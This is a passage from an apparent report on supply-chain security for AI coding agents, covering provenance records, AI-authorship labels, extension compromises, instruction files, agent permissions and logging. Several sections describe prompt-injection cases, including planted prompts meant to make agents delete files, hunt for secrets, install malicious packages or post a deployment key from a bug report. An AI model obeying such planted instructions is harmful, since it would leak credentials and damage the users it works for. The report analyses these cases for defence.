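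Software can do all of this in moments once the customer has the expected values. These can come from the supplier, from the source repository or from the first version the customer accepted. The last method is the easiest, but if the first version came from an attacker, the customer will treat the attacker's values as the expected ones.

### Malware with a valid record

In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries, and every file had a valid provenance record. According to SLSA (2026), the attackers opened a pull request, and a badly configured workflow ran their code with the repository's privileges. That code planted malicious files in a cache that the release build later used. During that build, the planted code copied a login token from memory and used it to publish the packages.

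The records correctly named the builder, the repository and the workflow. A customer who trusted npm's usual builder and ran the four checks above would have accepted the packages. npm's records meet Build L2, which does not require builds to be isolated from one another. SLSA's maintainers, who have an interest in defending their own levels, argue that a platform that met L3 would have stopped the attack. The argument is sound on this point, because L3 forbids one build from poisoning another's cache. Both runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, so an alert on packages published from failed runs could have exposed the attack within minutes.

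The same thing could happen with a coding agent that an attacker controls. If the agent's change passes review, the build platform will produce an accurate, signed record of a harmful program.

### What the record leaves out

The shop's record leads to a single commit, but anyone investigating AI-generated code in that commit still lacks four facts:

- **Which lines a model wrote.** Git names an author for the whole commit, and the developer may have rewritten half of the agent's draft before saving it.
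- **Which model and version wrote them.** This matters because, as Endor Labs found, two versions of one model can differ widely in how often they write insecure code.
- **What the model had read.** The prompt, the instruction file, a web page or the output of a connector may have contained a mistake or an attacker's text.
- **Who understood the result.** An approval shows that someone accepted the change, but that person may not be able to explain it.

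A source-track record lists the contributors, but if a coding agent works through a developer's account, the record lists only the developer. *AgenTag* (2026), a study of how to identify coding agents, calls the submitting account an unreliable indicator for this reason.

A company cannot recover missing provenance information by running the prompt again, because the model may produce different code. The TODO Group (2026), a network of companies' open-source offices, concludes that organisations should preserve evidence of the process instead of trying to reproduce the model's decisions.

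### Ways to record AI involvement

The simplest method is a label in the commit message. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes agents that name themselves in a "Co-authored-by" line, appear as the main author, or add a line such as "Generated by: Claude". Other agents leave no label. Some open-source projects ask for more detail. According to *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), the project picoclaw requires contributors to state whether AI wrote all of a change, most of it, or little or none. Terraform, a tool for managing cloud infrastructure, asks agents to identify themselves in pull request titles and offers faster processing in return.

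Labels are easy to remove. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code lets users replace its label with any text and that Cursor lets them turn it off. The Visual Studio Code editor changed its default for naming Copilot as co-author in three consecutive releases, so a company that relies on the default could lose its labels through a routine update.

A signed statement is harder to alter. Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance*, a guide from a small software project, recommends adding AI details to the SLSA record as an extension and signing it with the build job's identity. The signature identifies the build job that made the statement. But the build starts after the code exists, so the job has to take the AI details from a commit label or a file that someone else supplied. If the developer deleted the label, the signed record will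 also lack those details. A statement signed by the agent's own platform while the agent is working would be better evidence.

Under SLSA's rules, a verifier ignores extension fields it doesn't recognise, and deleting a field should not turn a rejection into an acceptance. A policy of rejecting any release marked "AI-generated" breaks the second rule, because a supplier could pass by removing the mark. It is safer to require a positive statement, for example that a person reviewed every AI-generated change, because a supplier who deletes that statement fails the check. The source track also lets organisations add their own properties, but each organisation decides what its properties mean, so two suppliers could use the same name for very different reviews.

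OpenFab, an experimental open-source project that the TODO Group describes, records more of the process. It turns a written request into a specification with automatic checks, produces the code, runs the checks and signs a record if they pass. A set number of people must approve the change before it can merge, and their approvals become part of the evidence. The agent's instruction file is also under version control. The record stays with the repository, so an auditor can verify it without relying on the original hosting service. A developer who copies code from a chatbot outside this workflow would presumably leave no such record.

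Session logs are the most complete provenance record, since they can contain the prompts, the files an agent read and the commands it ran. They may also contain passwords, and few people would read a long log in full. A company can keep the log in restricted storage and put only its hash in the commit. An investigator can then use the hash to confirm that nobody has edited the log since the commit.

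### Bills of materials for models

*Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) explains that two common SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for machine-learning models that cover training data, origin, licensing and integrity. It also describes a community project under the US cybersecurity agency CISA to define such fields, and a UK project, TAIBOM, that aims to cover everything from training data to a system's results.

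These extensions describe software that contains a model. If the online shop's software contains no model, its SBOM would leave the model fields empty, even if a model wrote every line of the code. Listing the coding agent's model would be misleading, because customers don't receive that model and cannot be affected by a later flaw in it.

The TODO Group uses the term "AI Bill of Materials" differently, for a record of how AI was used to write the software. It says the scope and terminology of such a record are still open questions. Customers who ask suppliers for an "AI-BOM" should therefore specify which kind they mean, because a supplier could truthfully provide an inventory of models without disclosing anything about its coding agents.

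### How reliable labels and detectors are

Voluntary labels miss a great deal of AI-generated code. Kraishan (2025), in *The AI Attribution Paradox*, examined 14,300 GitHub commits from 2023 to 2025 and found that 29.5% explicitly credited an AI tool. The share was 80.5% for Claude and 9.0% for Copilot. Part of this gap may come from the tools' default settings rather than differences in developers' honesty. Explicit credit rose from almost nothing in early 2024 to 40% in late 2025.

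The true rate of disclosure is probably lower. Kraishan found the commits by searching their messages for the names of AI tools and related terms, so the sample excludes developers who used AI without mentioning it. Commits that explicitly credited AI also drew 23% more questions and 21% more comments, which gives busy developers a small reason to leave the credit out.

Detecting AI-generated code after the fact works poorly. Horikawa and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories, removed the labels of five coding agents, and trained detectors to distinguish the agents' commits from human ones. Given one commit of each kind, the best detector rated the agent's as more likely to be AI-generated about 86% of the time. But agents had written only 5.9% of the commits in the test, so even a modest error rate among human commits produced many false alarms. At most 33% of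 the commits that a detector flagged had carried an agent's label. Some of the rest may also have been AI-generated, because the researchers counted any commit without a recognised label as human.

The detectors relied mostly on the length of the commit message and the size of the change. The median message was 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for humans, so instructing the agent to write short messages would hide much of the difference. The detectors also did poorly on agents that were not in their training data. One scored 0.524 on Claude Code, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

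Tests on code alone give similar results. *AICD Bench* (2026) contains two million samples from 77 models in nine programming languages. When the samples differed from the training data, even the best detector did worse than random guessing at separating human from AI-generated code. Detectors had particular trouble with code that people and models had written together, which is common in practice.

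*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) reports a much better score, 97.2% on 33,580 pull requests. But the task was to identify which of five known agents had submitted each one, and the dataset included no human work. *AgenTag* also questions whether such classifiers recognise an agent's habits or just leftover templates and labels.

It can be hard to prove later whether code was AI-generated. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, but the contributor said that AI had provided only autocompletion. The commits had no label for AI use, and the available evidence doesn't settle who was right. A company that wants to know which of its code is AI-generated has to record this when the code is written.

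### Licences and copied code

An SBOM can list the licence of every package, which helps a company comply with open-source licences. It does not help if a model reproduces someone else's code without naming the source, because the project gains no package for the SBOM to list. The provenance record points to the company's own commit, and a label saying that AI wrote the passage doesn't identify the original either. A similarity scanner can compare new code with public repositories, although it may miss a passage that the model has reworded. Authorship records may also matter for the company's own copyright, because US courts have required a human author.

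### Whether to record AI use or prove the checks

People who want AI use recorded mainly want the records for when something goes wrong. Sheh and Geappen compare AI supply chains with food production, where batch numbers let a manufacturer recall only the contaminated products. Suppose the shop discovers that an attacker had altered an instruction file for two weeks in March. If it recorded which sessions used that file, it can re-examine just the changes from those sessions, perhaps 60. Otherwise it has to recheck everything its agents might have written in that period, and the detection studies suggest that it could not reliably identify which changes those were.

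Others argue that knowing who or what wrote code does little to show whether it is safe. Villa argues that the SSDF should move from tracking AI use to requiring proof that code met defined standards before release, regardless of its author. Villa accepts tracking as a minimum but considers it insufficient. A missing login check is equally dangerous whether a person or a model left it out, and a customer can do more with a test result than with the name of a model. Labels also depend on developers being honest, whereas a required check applies even to those who would hide their use of AI. One of SLSA's own principles, "Trust code, not individuals", reflects similar reasoning.

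Villa's own employer, Sonar, found no correlation between passing unit tests and the security or quality of the code in more than 4,400 AI-authored submissions. A signed certificate that the unit tests passed would therefore be weak evidence of security.

The case for checks is stronger when deciding whether to release code, because a label alone is no reason to accept or reject a change. Records become valuable when a flaw has passed every check and the company needs to find out where else it might be. Basic records also take little effort if software creates them. The shop could have its agent platform add the tool, the model version and the hashes of the instruction file and session log to each commit, and have the repository reject any agent commit that lacks them. It could then attach signed test and review results to the same commit, which SLSA's source track already allows. Developers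 who paste in AI-generated code by hand would still have to declare it.

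## Controls on coding tools, extensions and connectors

The agent platform that would attach those records to each commit is itself software, with parts from several suppliers. Security frameworks cover development tools through controls on suppliers, approved software, configuration and developers' machines. These controls fit a commercial program that an IT department installs and updates, but they fit less well when a developer adds a connector written by a volunteer in a minute, or when a text file changes what the tool does.

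### The parts of a coding tool

The table matches the six main parts of an AI coding tool to the closest controls in SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27002. A skill is a reusable set of instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts. A plugin is a bundle that can include skills, connectors and programs.

| Part | Usual supplier | How it changes | Closest controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model service | An AI company, sometimes through a cloud provider | On the provider's servers, with nothing for the customer to install | SA-9, SR-6; ISO 5.19 to 5.23 |
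| Editor extension or command-line program | The tool's maker, through a marketplace or package registry | Often automatically | CM-7, CM-11, CM-14; ISO 8.19 |
| Packages the program depends on | Many open-source developers | With the program, or whenever someone reinstalls it | SR-3, SR-4; ISO 5.21 |
| Connectors | Software companies, volunteers or the organisation itself | Like a package if it runs locally, otherwise on someone else's server | CM-7, CM-11 if local; SA-9 if remote |
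| Skills and plugins | The tool's maker, other companies or other users | From a marketplace, or when someone copies the files | CM-3, CM-7, CM-11; ISO 8.19 |
| Instruction files | The project's developers, or whoever they copied the file from | With any edit to the project | CM-3, CM-6; ISO 8.9, 8.32 |

Installing an extension through a marketplace increases the number of organisations that handle the file. Cursor, an AI code editor based on Microsoft's VS Code, takes its extensions from Open VSX, a public registry run by the Eclipse Foundation, and serves them from its own cache. Anthropic's Claude Code extension therefore passes through Anthropic, the Eclipse Foundation and Cursor's maker before it reaches a Cursor user, and an attacker who breaks into any of the three may be able to alter it.

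The program also changes quickly. Soldani checked the first version of the Claude Code handbook against release 2.1.241 on 23 August 2026 and the next version against release 2.1.322 on 12 November, so the last part of the release number rose by 81 in 81 days. If an organisation approves Claude Code only once a year, most of the releases it runs will be newer than the approval.

In Claude Code, enabling even a small plugin can add programs to the machine, start background processes and replace the system prompt, the instructions that shape the model's behaviour in a session. Soldani therefore correctly treats plugins, skills and MCP servers as software dependencies, even though many consist mostly of text.

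### What the controls require

SSDF practice PO.3 covers toolchains, the sets of tools that a team uses to develop software. An organisation specifies which tools or types of tool each toolchain must or should include (PO.3.1), follows recommended security practices when it deploys, operates and maintains them (PO.3.2), and configures them to leave records of secure development (PO.3.3). Booth and colleagues' examples for PO.3.2 include assessing each tool's security, monitoring its logs for unusual behaviour, and regularly verifying its integrity and provenance.

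PO.5 covers development environments. PO.5.1 is to separate and protect each environment, for example by limiting internet access to what is necessary. PO.5.2 is to secure "development endpoints", mainly developers' machines. Booth and colleagues suggest giving these machines only the functionality their users need, and using separate machines for development and for all other work. PO.6.1, which is new in the 2025 draft, is to keep improving these environments as threats change and teams adopt new tools. This gives a security team a good reason to revisit its earlier decisions when developers start using a coding agent.

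SP 800-53 spreads the same subject over several controls. SA-9 on external services and CM-3 on change control apply here as they do elsewhere. The others are:

- SR-6 (supplier assessments and reviews): assess the supply-chain risks of suppliers and of what they provide, as often as the organisation specifies.
- CM-7 (least functionality): limit systems to the functions the organisation needs. The enhancement CM-7(5) blocks all software except what is on an approved list.
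- CM-11 (user-installed software): set rules for what users may install, enforce them and monitor compliance.
- CM-6 (configuration settings): use the most restrictive settings that still allow the work, and approve any exceptions.
- CM-14 (signed components): block the installation of specified components unless they carry a digital signature from a certificate the organisation has approved.

Booth and colleagues cite CM-6, CM-11, CM-14 and other controls for the tasks under PO.3, but not SA-9 or SR-6. A team that relied on these references would treat a coding agent as an installed program and could overlook the model service behind it, which does most of the processing.

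Control 5.22 of ISO/IEC 27002 supplements the other supplier controls with a duty to monitor suppliers and manage changes in their services. Control 8.19 covers installing software on "operational systems". A company that takes this term to mean only production servers may not apply the control to developers' laptops, where most coding tools run.

### Where the fit is poor

Organisations often carry out SR-6 and ISO 5.19 by sending suppliers a questionnaire on topics such as staff training, encryption and incident plans. An AI company can answer it, but a volunteer who maintains a popular connector has no staff to train and no obligation to reply. Without a reply, the customer cannot use the questionnaire to judge whether the connector is safe.

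The organisation can assess the connector's code instead. It reviews one version, runs its own copy of that version, and repeats the review for each update. This is practical for a small connector that runs locally. If the connector runs on a server run by an unknown party, the published code is weak evidence of what the connector does, because the server may be running something else. The organisation then cannot hold a supplier to an agreement or inspect the running software, so it should not give the connector access to private code.

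A customer can assess the company that provides a model service, but the assessment reveals little about the next model. The provider can replace the model without changing the product name. Because nothing changes on the customer's machine, the replacement does not trigger the customer's own CM-3 process. ISO 5.22 and the monitoring part of SA-9 come closest to covering this. Even a provider with a good audit report can follow its change procedure perfectly and still release a model that writes less secure code.

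A customer can reduce the uncertainty by choosing a fixed model version where the provider offers one, asking for notice before the provider withdraws it, and rerunning a set of its own coding tasks after each change. The coding tool must also use the chosen version. In an Endor Labs test, Cursor served a mix of model variants under one name.

Approved-software lists tend to identify software by name, which makes them vulnerable to counterfeits. *Fake Open VSX Extensions Harvest Private Repo and CI Data* (Mascellino, 2026) reports 77 counterfeit extensions on Open VSX that contacted the same internet domain. Of these, 19 collected identity data from code repositories and automated build systems. A developer who knew only the name of an approved extension could have installed the imitation.

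Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks* reports that the security firm Koi found Cursor, Windsurf and two other editors based on VS Code recommending extensions that did not exist on the Open VSX registry. The editors had inherited Microsoft's list of recommended extensions, but many of those extensions were missing from Open VSX, so an attacker could have claimed the unused names. The risk resembles that of package names invented by AI models, except that here ordinary software made the recommendation.

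Checking an extension's publisher as well as its name helps, but an extension published with a stolen token appears under the genuine publisher's name. The Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) confirms that developers had accidentally exposed publishing tokens in public repositories, and that attackers could have used a small number of them to publish or modify extensions.

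### Four compromised tools

In July 2025 an attacker inserted a prompt into Amazon Q Developer, a VS Code extension with nearly a million installs. The prompt was meant to make the coding agent delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon traced the intrusion to a token with excessive permissions in its build process. Security researchers alerted the company, which said a syntax error had prevented the malicious code from running and that no customer resources were affected.

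The failures were in Amazon's own controls on access and code changes. A customer's list of approved extensions would have allowed the extension, because it came from Amazon through the official marketplace. A supplier assessment would have allowed it too, since few companies would have given Amazon a low rating.

A month later, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular build tool, on the npm registry. A user's report helped expose them within hours, but by then stolen credentials had appeared in more than a thousand public GitHub repositories. The malicious code also looked for AI coding tools on the machine, including Claude Code, and prompted them to search for files worth stealing. Checks on third-party packages apply to the malicious Nx versions. PO.5.2 and CM-7 cover the misuse of AI tools, because an attacker can exploit an approved agent that its owner no longer uses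 and could remove without loss.

The compromise of the Nx Console extension in May probably had the most serious consequences of the 2026 incidents. Nx (2026), the company behind the build tool, traced it to one contributor's machine, where a routine update on 11 May had installed a malicious package from the TanStack attack. The attacker stole the contributor's credentials and, according to Nx, was active in the company's GitHub repositories undetected for seven days. On 18 May the attacker published a malicious version of the extension, which was available for 39 minutes.

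Microsoft's marketplace recorded 28 installs of it and Open VSX recorded 41 downloads from 21 addresses, but Nx's own data suggested that the true number might be much higher. Nx told everyone who had automatic updates on during those 39 minutes to assume that attackers had compromised their machine.

The number of users a malicious extension affects is a poor guide to the damage it does. *Nx Console VS Code Extension Compromised* (Kurmi, 2026) reports that GitHub lost about 3,800 internal code repositories after a malicious VS Code extension compromised one employee's device. GitHub did not name the extension, but the timing suggests it was Nx Console. Nx's chief executive said the company was working with GitHub and Microsoft on the effects of the malicious version.

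Corgea (2026), a security vendor, reports that CISA gave federal agencies until 10 June to deal with the compromise. It advises companies to treat that date as the latest they should act, because attackers can use stolen tokens immediately. An agency could have met the deadline and still acted 23 days after an attacker began using its credentials.

Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces the October 2026 tampering with the Claude Code extension to Fireworks, a company that trained and ran models for Cursor and had exposed an access key. The attacker used the key to copy stored records of coding sessions, a few of which contained working credentials. The attacker then used those credentials to reach other internal tools and eventually the marketplace cache, where they replaced Anthropic's extension with a malicious copy.

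Cursor's *Security notice* says that the malicious copy of the extension was available for about 11 hours on 29 October and tried to install a persistent backdoor on users' machines. The installation failed on most machines because the extension lacked administrator rights, but the extension still sent details of the machine to the attacker. At most 5,000 users received it. *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (Hall, 2026) reports that the security company Phorion detected the backdoor. It adds that extensions run with the permissions of the editor and its user, so a malicious one can access local files immediately.

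A customer who assessed Cursor would still have missed the weak point, which was at Cursor's supplier. ISO 5.21 covers risks further up the supply chain, but most customers can do little more than ask who the suppliers are. The integrity check in PO.3.2 would have worked better. Open VSX never held the malicious copy, so comparing the file from Cursor's cache with the one on Open VSX would have exposed the difference.

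### Lists, versions and signatures

The table shows whether four common safeguards would have kept the malicious version off a customer's machine in each incident.

| Safeguard | Amazon Q, 2025 | Nx packages, 2025 | Nx Console, 2026 | Claude Code copy in Cursor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved list of tools and publishers | No | No | No | No |
| Fixed version, no automatic updates | Yes, for existing users | Yes, with a lock file | Yes, for existing users | Yes, for existing users |
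| Wait of 14 days before installing a release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Comparison with the developer's published copy | No | No | No | Yes |

The approved list fails against all four attacks because each used the name of a trusted developer. It is still worth having because it keeps out counterfeits and tools that nobody has assessed. Each entry should give the marketplace, the publisher's exact identifier and the approved version, because the same extension name may belong to different people in two marketplaces. The list must also be kept where developers can't change it. Soldani notes that managed policy is the only layer of control in Claude Code that a user cannot switch off.

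Delaying installation works much better. Rescana (2026), another security vendor, recommends a minimum age for extensions, and even a one-day wait would have stopped the Nx Console release. The last column has "probably" because the result depends on the attacker's choice of recent versions. Someone with access to the cache could just as easily have replaced a version from the previous summer, which would have passed any minimum-age check.

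A company can close that gap by recording each file's hash at approval and distributing the file from its own store. Signatures do a similar job under CM-14, but their value depends on who signed. A developer's signature would expose a copy that someone altered in the marketplace, but a signature that the marketplace adds at delivery might not, since an attacker inside the marketplace could get the altered copy validly signed.

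Pinning a tool to one version conflicts with another example under PO.3.2, which is to update tools to fix their vulnerabilities. Reviewing new versions also takes time. At an hour per review, checking every Claude Code release between Soldani's two checks would have taken a company up to 81 hours. Approving one release every two weeks would have taken about six hours, but urgent fixes would need a faster route, as they do for packages.

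These safeguards mostly concern installation, but PO.5.2 also limits the damage afterwards. If a developer's machine can reach only the repositories for that developer's current work, a malicious extension cannot copy thousands of others. The attack on Nx required compromising only one contributor's machine. Separate machines for development and email are expensive and unpopular with developers, but a company could start with the few people who can publish its software.

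The inventory should record when each tool was installed as well as its version. Cursor's first notice listed only version 2.1.313 of the Claude Code extension, but its later update also listed 2.1.312. A security team that searched only for 2.1.313 would have missed some affected machines. Cursor also warned that uninstalling the extension might not be enough, because it left separate scripts running.

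### Instruction files as configuration

An instruction file written entirely in ordinary English can change which packages an agent installs and which tests it runs. In the SSDF, it fits best under PS.1.1, which covers "configuration as code" as well as source code. CM-3 applies if the company includes instruction files among the types of change it controls, but many companies chose those types before such files existed.

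CM-6 fits instruction files less well. Software can check that every machine has the right value for a setting such as "automatic updates: off", but an instruction such as "prefer well-maintained libraries" has no correct value to check, and the model may not follow it. Soldani describes instructions in a project file as preferences and permission rules as controls. Writing "never read the password file" in an instruction file therefore does not restrict access to the password file.

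The same unreliability undermines a security rule, which has to work every time. It does not protect the company from an attacker, because a malicious instruction may need to work only once.

Software-installation controls rarely apply to instruction files, because nobody installs them. They usually arrive when a developer downloads a project, but not always. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) describes a case that the company Forever Security published in October 2026, in which an instruction file in a Downloads folder was written to make OpenAI's Codex install a malicious package. A company that reviewed every instruction file in its own repositories would have missed it. Starting agents only inside project folders would help, as would the limits on what a running agent can install and access over the network.

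A named owner should approve each change to the agent instruction files in the company's own repositories. The reviewer should use a viewer that shows invisible characters and look for commands, web addresses, package names and anything that tells the agent to skip a check. Developers should also read the instruction files in an outside project before they start an agent there.

Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, goes further and proposes managing these files like software packages. The paper's survey of 10,008 public GitHub repositories found 6,145 agent configuration files, including instruction files and related settings, across 846 repositories. For comparison, the survey also covered 24,436 workflow files, which control automated builds and tests.

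| Measure | Agent configuration files | Workflow files |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of saved changes | 1 | 7 |
| Saved once and never revised | 58% | 14% |
| Median age | 4 months | 17 months |
| Median changes per month | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| States explicit permissions | 0.5% | 33% |

Much of the difference in revisions comes from age, as the monthly rates show. Madatha treats the permissions figure as only indicative, because it rests on 31 files and an unreliable search method. Having few revisions is not necessarily a fault, since a short file that was right the first time needs none, but a file that nobody has touched since a change of model is worth reviewing again.

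Madatha's main finding is that 10.1% of the files were exact duplicates of files in other, independent repositories, which suggests that developers share agent configurations as components without recording where they came from. The evidence for this is weaker than the paper implies, because the percentage covers all 30,581 files, about 80% of which are workflow files. The paper gives no separate figure for agent configurations, so the share of them that are duplicates could be much higher or lower. The survey also left out AGENTS.md, the instruction file that Codex reads.

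The proposed system, Rel(AI)Build, stores one approved copy of each agent definition and its SHA-256 hash in a central registry. When a developer installs a definition, the system recalculates the hash and stops if it doesn't match the stored hash. Otherwise, it converts the definition into the formats of seven coding tools, records what it installed in a lock file, and adds an entry to an audit log. It also blocks definitions that request more tools than their permission level allows.

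Madatha also matches each definition to the minimum fields of an SBOM. The registry's owner is the supplier, the hash is the version, and the skills and reference files it uses are the dependencies. The system cannot yet export this inventory in a standard SBOM format, but the inventory would still be valuable after an attack. In the earlier example of an instruction file that an attacker had altered for two weeks, the online shop could look up every project that had installed the altered version.

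In tests, all 237 definitions in the registry converted correctly to the seven formats. The system also caught every deliberate violation: 10 altered files, 15 definitions with excessive permissions and 20 forbidden commands or file paths. Madatha, who designed the system, says these tests only confirm that the detectors recognise what they were written to recognise. The tests don't show whether the system prevents attacks or how much it slows developers down.

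By default, any program running under the developer's account can read the key that protects the lock file and forge a valid entry. In the published pseudocode, each hash in the audit log covers only its own line, so someone could delete a line without leaving a trace. Madatha describes the log as hash-chained, but in a hash chain each entry normally depends on the one before it. A company that wanted evidence for an auditor would need to send the log to a separate system.

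The system also scores how far a file has drifted from the last version that a person reviewed. It divides the number of different words that the two versions share by the number of different words in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A similarity score of 0.80 or more counts as low risk. If the reviewed file has 100 different words, an attacker can add 25 new ones, enough for a complete malicious instruction, and still score 100/125, or exactly 0.80. Each word counts only once, so deleting "never" from "never install unapproved packages" leaves the score at 1.0 if "never" appears anywhere else in the file. Both edits would change the hash, so a company that adopts this design should have a person read every change the hash reveals, however high the score.

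## Permissions and activity logs for coding agents

A coding agent with a valid login can do damage by following a bad instruction, even if nobody has tampered with the program. Compromised extensions and connectors add to the danger. Access controls limit what the agent can do with its login, and activity logs record what it did. Both depend on knowing who is acting, which is difficult when an agent works under the name of the developer using it.

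### One account for a developer and an agent

A coding agent on a developer's laptop usually runs under the developer's own account, and the operating system treats it like any other program they run. The agent can read the developer's files, use the access keys stored there and send changes to the repository in the developer's name. According to Soldani, Claude Code also connects to outside services under the user's identity and can control a browser where the user is already logged in.

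Suppose a repository's log shows that the account `m.ortiz` deleted a branch. Ortiz may have typed the command herself, she may have asked a coding agent to tidy up, or the agent may have acted on something it read in a file. The log entry is the same in all three cases because the server records only whose key it received.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, warns that running agents under local user accounts undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who took an action even if that person denies it. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and tying them to the user or system that operates it.

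Linking an agent's actions to a person matters as much as giving the agent a separate account. If 40 developers share one agent account, the log distinguishes agents' actions from people's but doesn't show which developer was responsible for a particular action. The shared account may also have access to repositories that some of those developers aren't allowed to open, and they could get the code by asking the agent for it. An agent should therefore be able to do only what its own role and the developer's permissions both allow.

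### What the controls require

| Purpose | SP 800-53 | ISO/IEC 27002 | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create, review and remove accounts | AC-2 | Identity management (5.16), access rights (5.18) | CC6.2 |
| Limit access to what the work needs | AC-6 | Access control (5.15), privileged access rights (8.2) | CC6.1, CC6.3 |
| Verify the identity of software | IA-9 | Identity management (5.16), authentication information (5.17) | CC6.1 |
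| Record activity | AU-2, AU-3, AU-12 | Logging (8.15) | CC7.2 |

AC-2 (account management) requires an organisation to define the types of account it allows, assign account managers, approve new accounts, monitor their use and review them regularly. NIST's examples of account types include service and temporary accounts, and an agent's account could be either. But several of the control's steps depend on changes in a person's employment, such as notifying account managers when a user leaves or changes jobs. An agent's project can end without any such change, so its account may stay open long afterwards. The enhancement AC-2(3) helps by requiring organisations to disable accounts that have been inactive for a set time or no longer belong to a user.

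Registering agents by hand may also be impractical, since Claude Code can delegate work to up to a thousand copies of itself in one run. AC-2(8) allows software to create and deactivate accounts as needed.

AC-6 (least privilege) covers users' processes as well as users, so it applies to an agent with or without its own account. NIST tells organisations to consider creating extra roles and accounts where least privilege requires them, according to the explanation reproduced by STIG Viewer. The hard part is deciding what access is "necessary", because an agent may get a different task with every prompt, while a person's job changes slowly.

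IA-9 (service identification and authentication) requires an organisation to identify and authenticate the services and applications it specifies before they communicate with others. A company that specifies only its payment service can meet IA-9 without identifying its coding agents. IA-2, the equivalent control for people, links each user's identity to the processes that act for that user. This description fits an agent running under a developer's login quite well. SP 800-53 therefore supports separate agent identities but does not clearly require them.

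The ISO/IEC 27002 guidance on control 5.16 directly covers identities for non-human entities and calls for separate approval and independent oversight of them. Control 5.17 covers the handling of passwords and keys, 5.18 covers granting and removing access, and 8.2 restricts privileged access. SOC 2 criterion CC6.2 requires a company to register and authorise users before it issues credentials, and CC6.3 requires it to base access on roles and least privilege. A company can apply both criteria to agents, but it has to state this in its own control descriptions.

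Under AU-2 in SP 800-53, the organisation chooses which types of event to log. AU-3 sets the minimum content of each record, and AU-12 requires the chosen systems to produce the records. A company that decided years ago to log only logins and permission changes could meet all three controls and have no record of the commands its agents run.

### Prompt injection as misuse of valid access

Access control normally involves authentication, which establishes who is making a request, and authorisation, which establishes whether that account is allowed to make it. Neither check establishes whose instructions a coding agent is following, and prompt injection exploits this gap.

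Suppose an attacker files a report about a broken discount code on an online shop's public bug tracker and adds a paragraph telling any AI tool to look up the deployment key and include it in a reply. When a developer asks an agent to fix the bug, the agent reads the report, opens the file that holds the key and posts the key in a comment on the tracker. If the agent runs under the developer's account, every step passes both checks, because the developer is allowed to do all of these things.

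Stronger authentication would not stop an attacker who plants instructions in a bug report, because the attack doesn't use stolen credentials. Telling the agent to ignore instructions in bug reports may lower the risk, but the agent has to act on bug reports to do its job, and the model can follow the wrong sentences. It is safer to set permissions on the assumption that the agent will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions.

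This leak required private information, text from an attacker and a way to send data out. An agent that fixes bugs has to read bug reports and source code, but the company can still keep credentials away from the agent and block most of the ways it could send data out.

### Permissions for an agent that fixes bugs

The shop might give its bug-fixing agent the following permissions.

| Area | Allowed automatically | With a person's approval | Always blocked | Controls |
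|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Its own account, with a one-hour token | A longer session | The developer's login | AC-2, IA-9; ISO 5.16, 5.17; CC6.1, CC6.2 |
| Read | The shop's code, the assigned bug report, invented test data | Code in another repository | Passwords, keys, customer data | AC-6; ISO 5.15, 5.18; CC6.1, CC6.3 |
| Write | Files on a new branch for this bug | Existing tests, the lock file | The main branch, instruction files, branch settings, build workflows | AC-6, CM-5; ISO 5.15, 8.4; CC6.3, CC8.1 |
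| Run | Tests and style checks in a container | Installation of a new package | Administrator commands, deployment | AC-6, CM-7; ISO 8.2; CC6.3, CC6.8 |
| Network | The model service, the shop's repository, the internal package registry | One more named address, for one session | Everything else | AC-4, SC-7(5); ISO 8.20; CC6.6 |

SC-7(5) blocks network traffic by default and allows it by exception. With these limits, the malicious bug report can do much less harm. The agent cannot open the deployment key, and it cannot post to the tracker because the tracker is not on its list of allowed network destinations. The company's own software fetches the report for the agent, and a developer writes the reply.

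A coding agent that is allowed to write and run tests can run almost any program by putting it in a test. A list of allowed commands therefore offers little protection by itself. The container, an isolated environment with its own files and network rules, has to enforce the other limits whatever program is running.

Network rules can also be too loose. If a company allows access to the whole code-hosting service instead of only its own repository, the agent can send code to an attacker's project on the same service. An attacker could also give the agent a key to the attacker's own account with the approved model service and have it upload files there. Routing requests through a company gateway that accepts only the company's credentials prevents such uploads.

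The token's one-hour lifetime limits the damage from a leak. NIST points out that an ordinary bearer token, like a static access key, works for anyone who obtains it. Some newer tokens work only if the sender also proves that it holds a separate cryptographic key. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

The approval column should stay short. If four agents each ask for permission every five minutes, the developer supervising them has to answer 48 requests an hour. NIST compares this to an attack in which criminals send someone login prompts until they accept one, and warns that users who get too many requests click "allow" without thinking. NIST also warns that an agent may ask its user for a password in the middle of a task, which would give the agent the developer's identity again.

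Tests and the approval of code changes still have to catch any weakness that a manipulated agent writes into the discount code on its own branch. With tight permissions, a bug that involves a second repository will stop the agent until somebody responds, and frustrated developers may go back to running it under their own accounts.

### What a log entry should contain

AU-3 requires each record to show what happened, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or things involved. For an agent, the company needs a few more details. An invented entry might look like this:

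```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-01T10:42:07Z",
  "session": "bug-1184-run-3",
  "agent": "shop-bugfix-agent",
  "responsible_person": "m.ortiz",
  "model_version": "example-model-2026-11-15",
  "tool_call": "run: npm test",
  "outcome": "exit code 1, 2 of 48 tests failed",
  "approval": "automatic, rule run-tests-v4"
}
```

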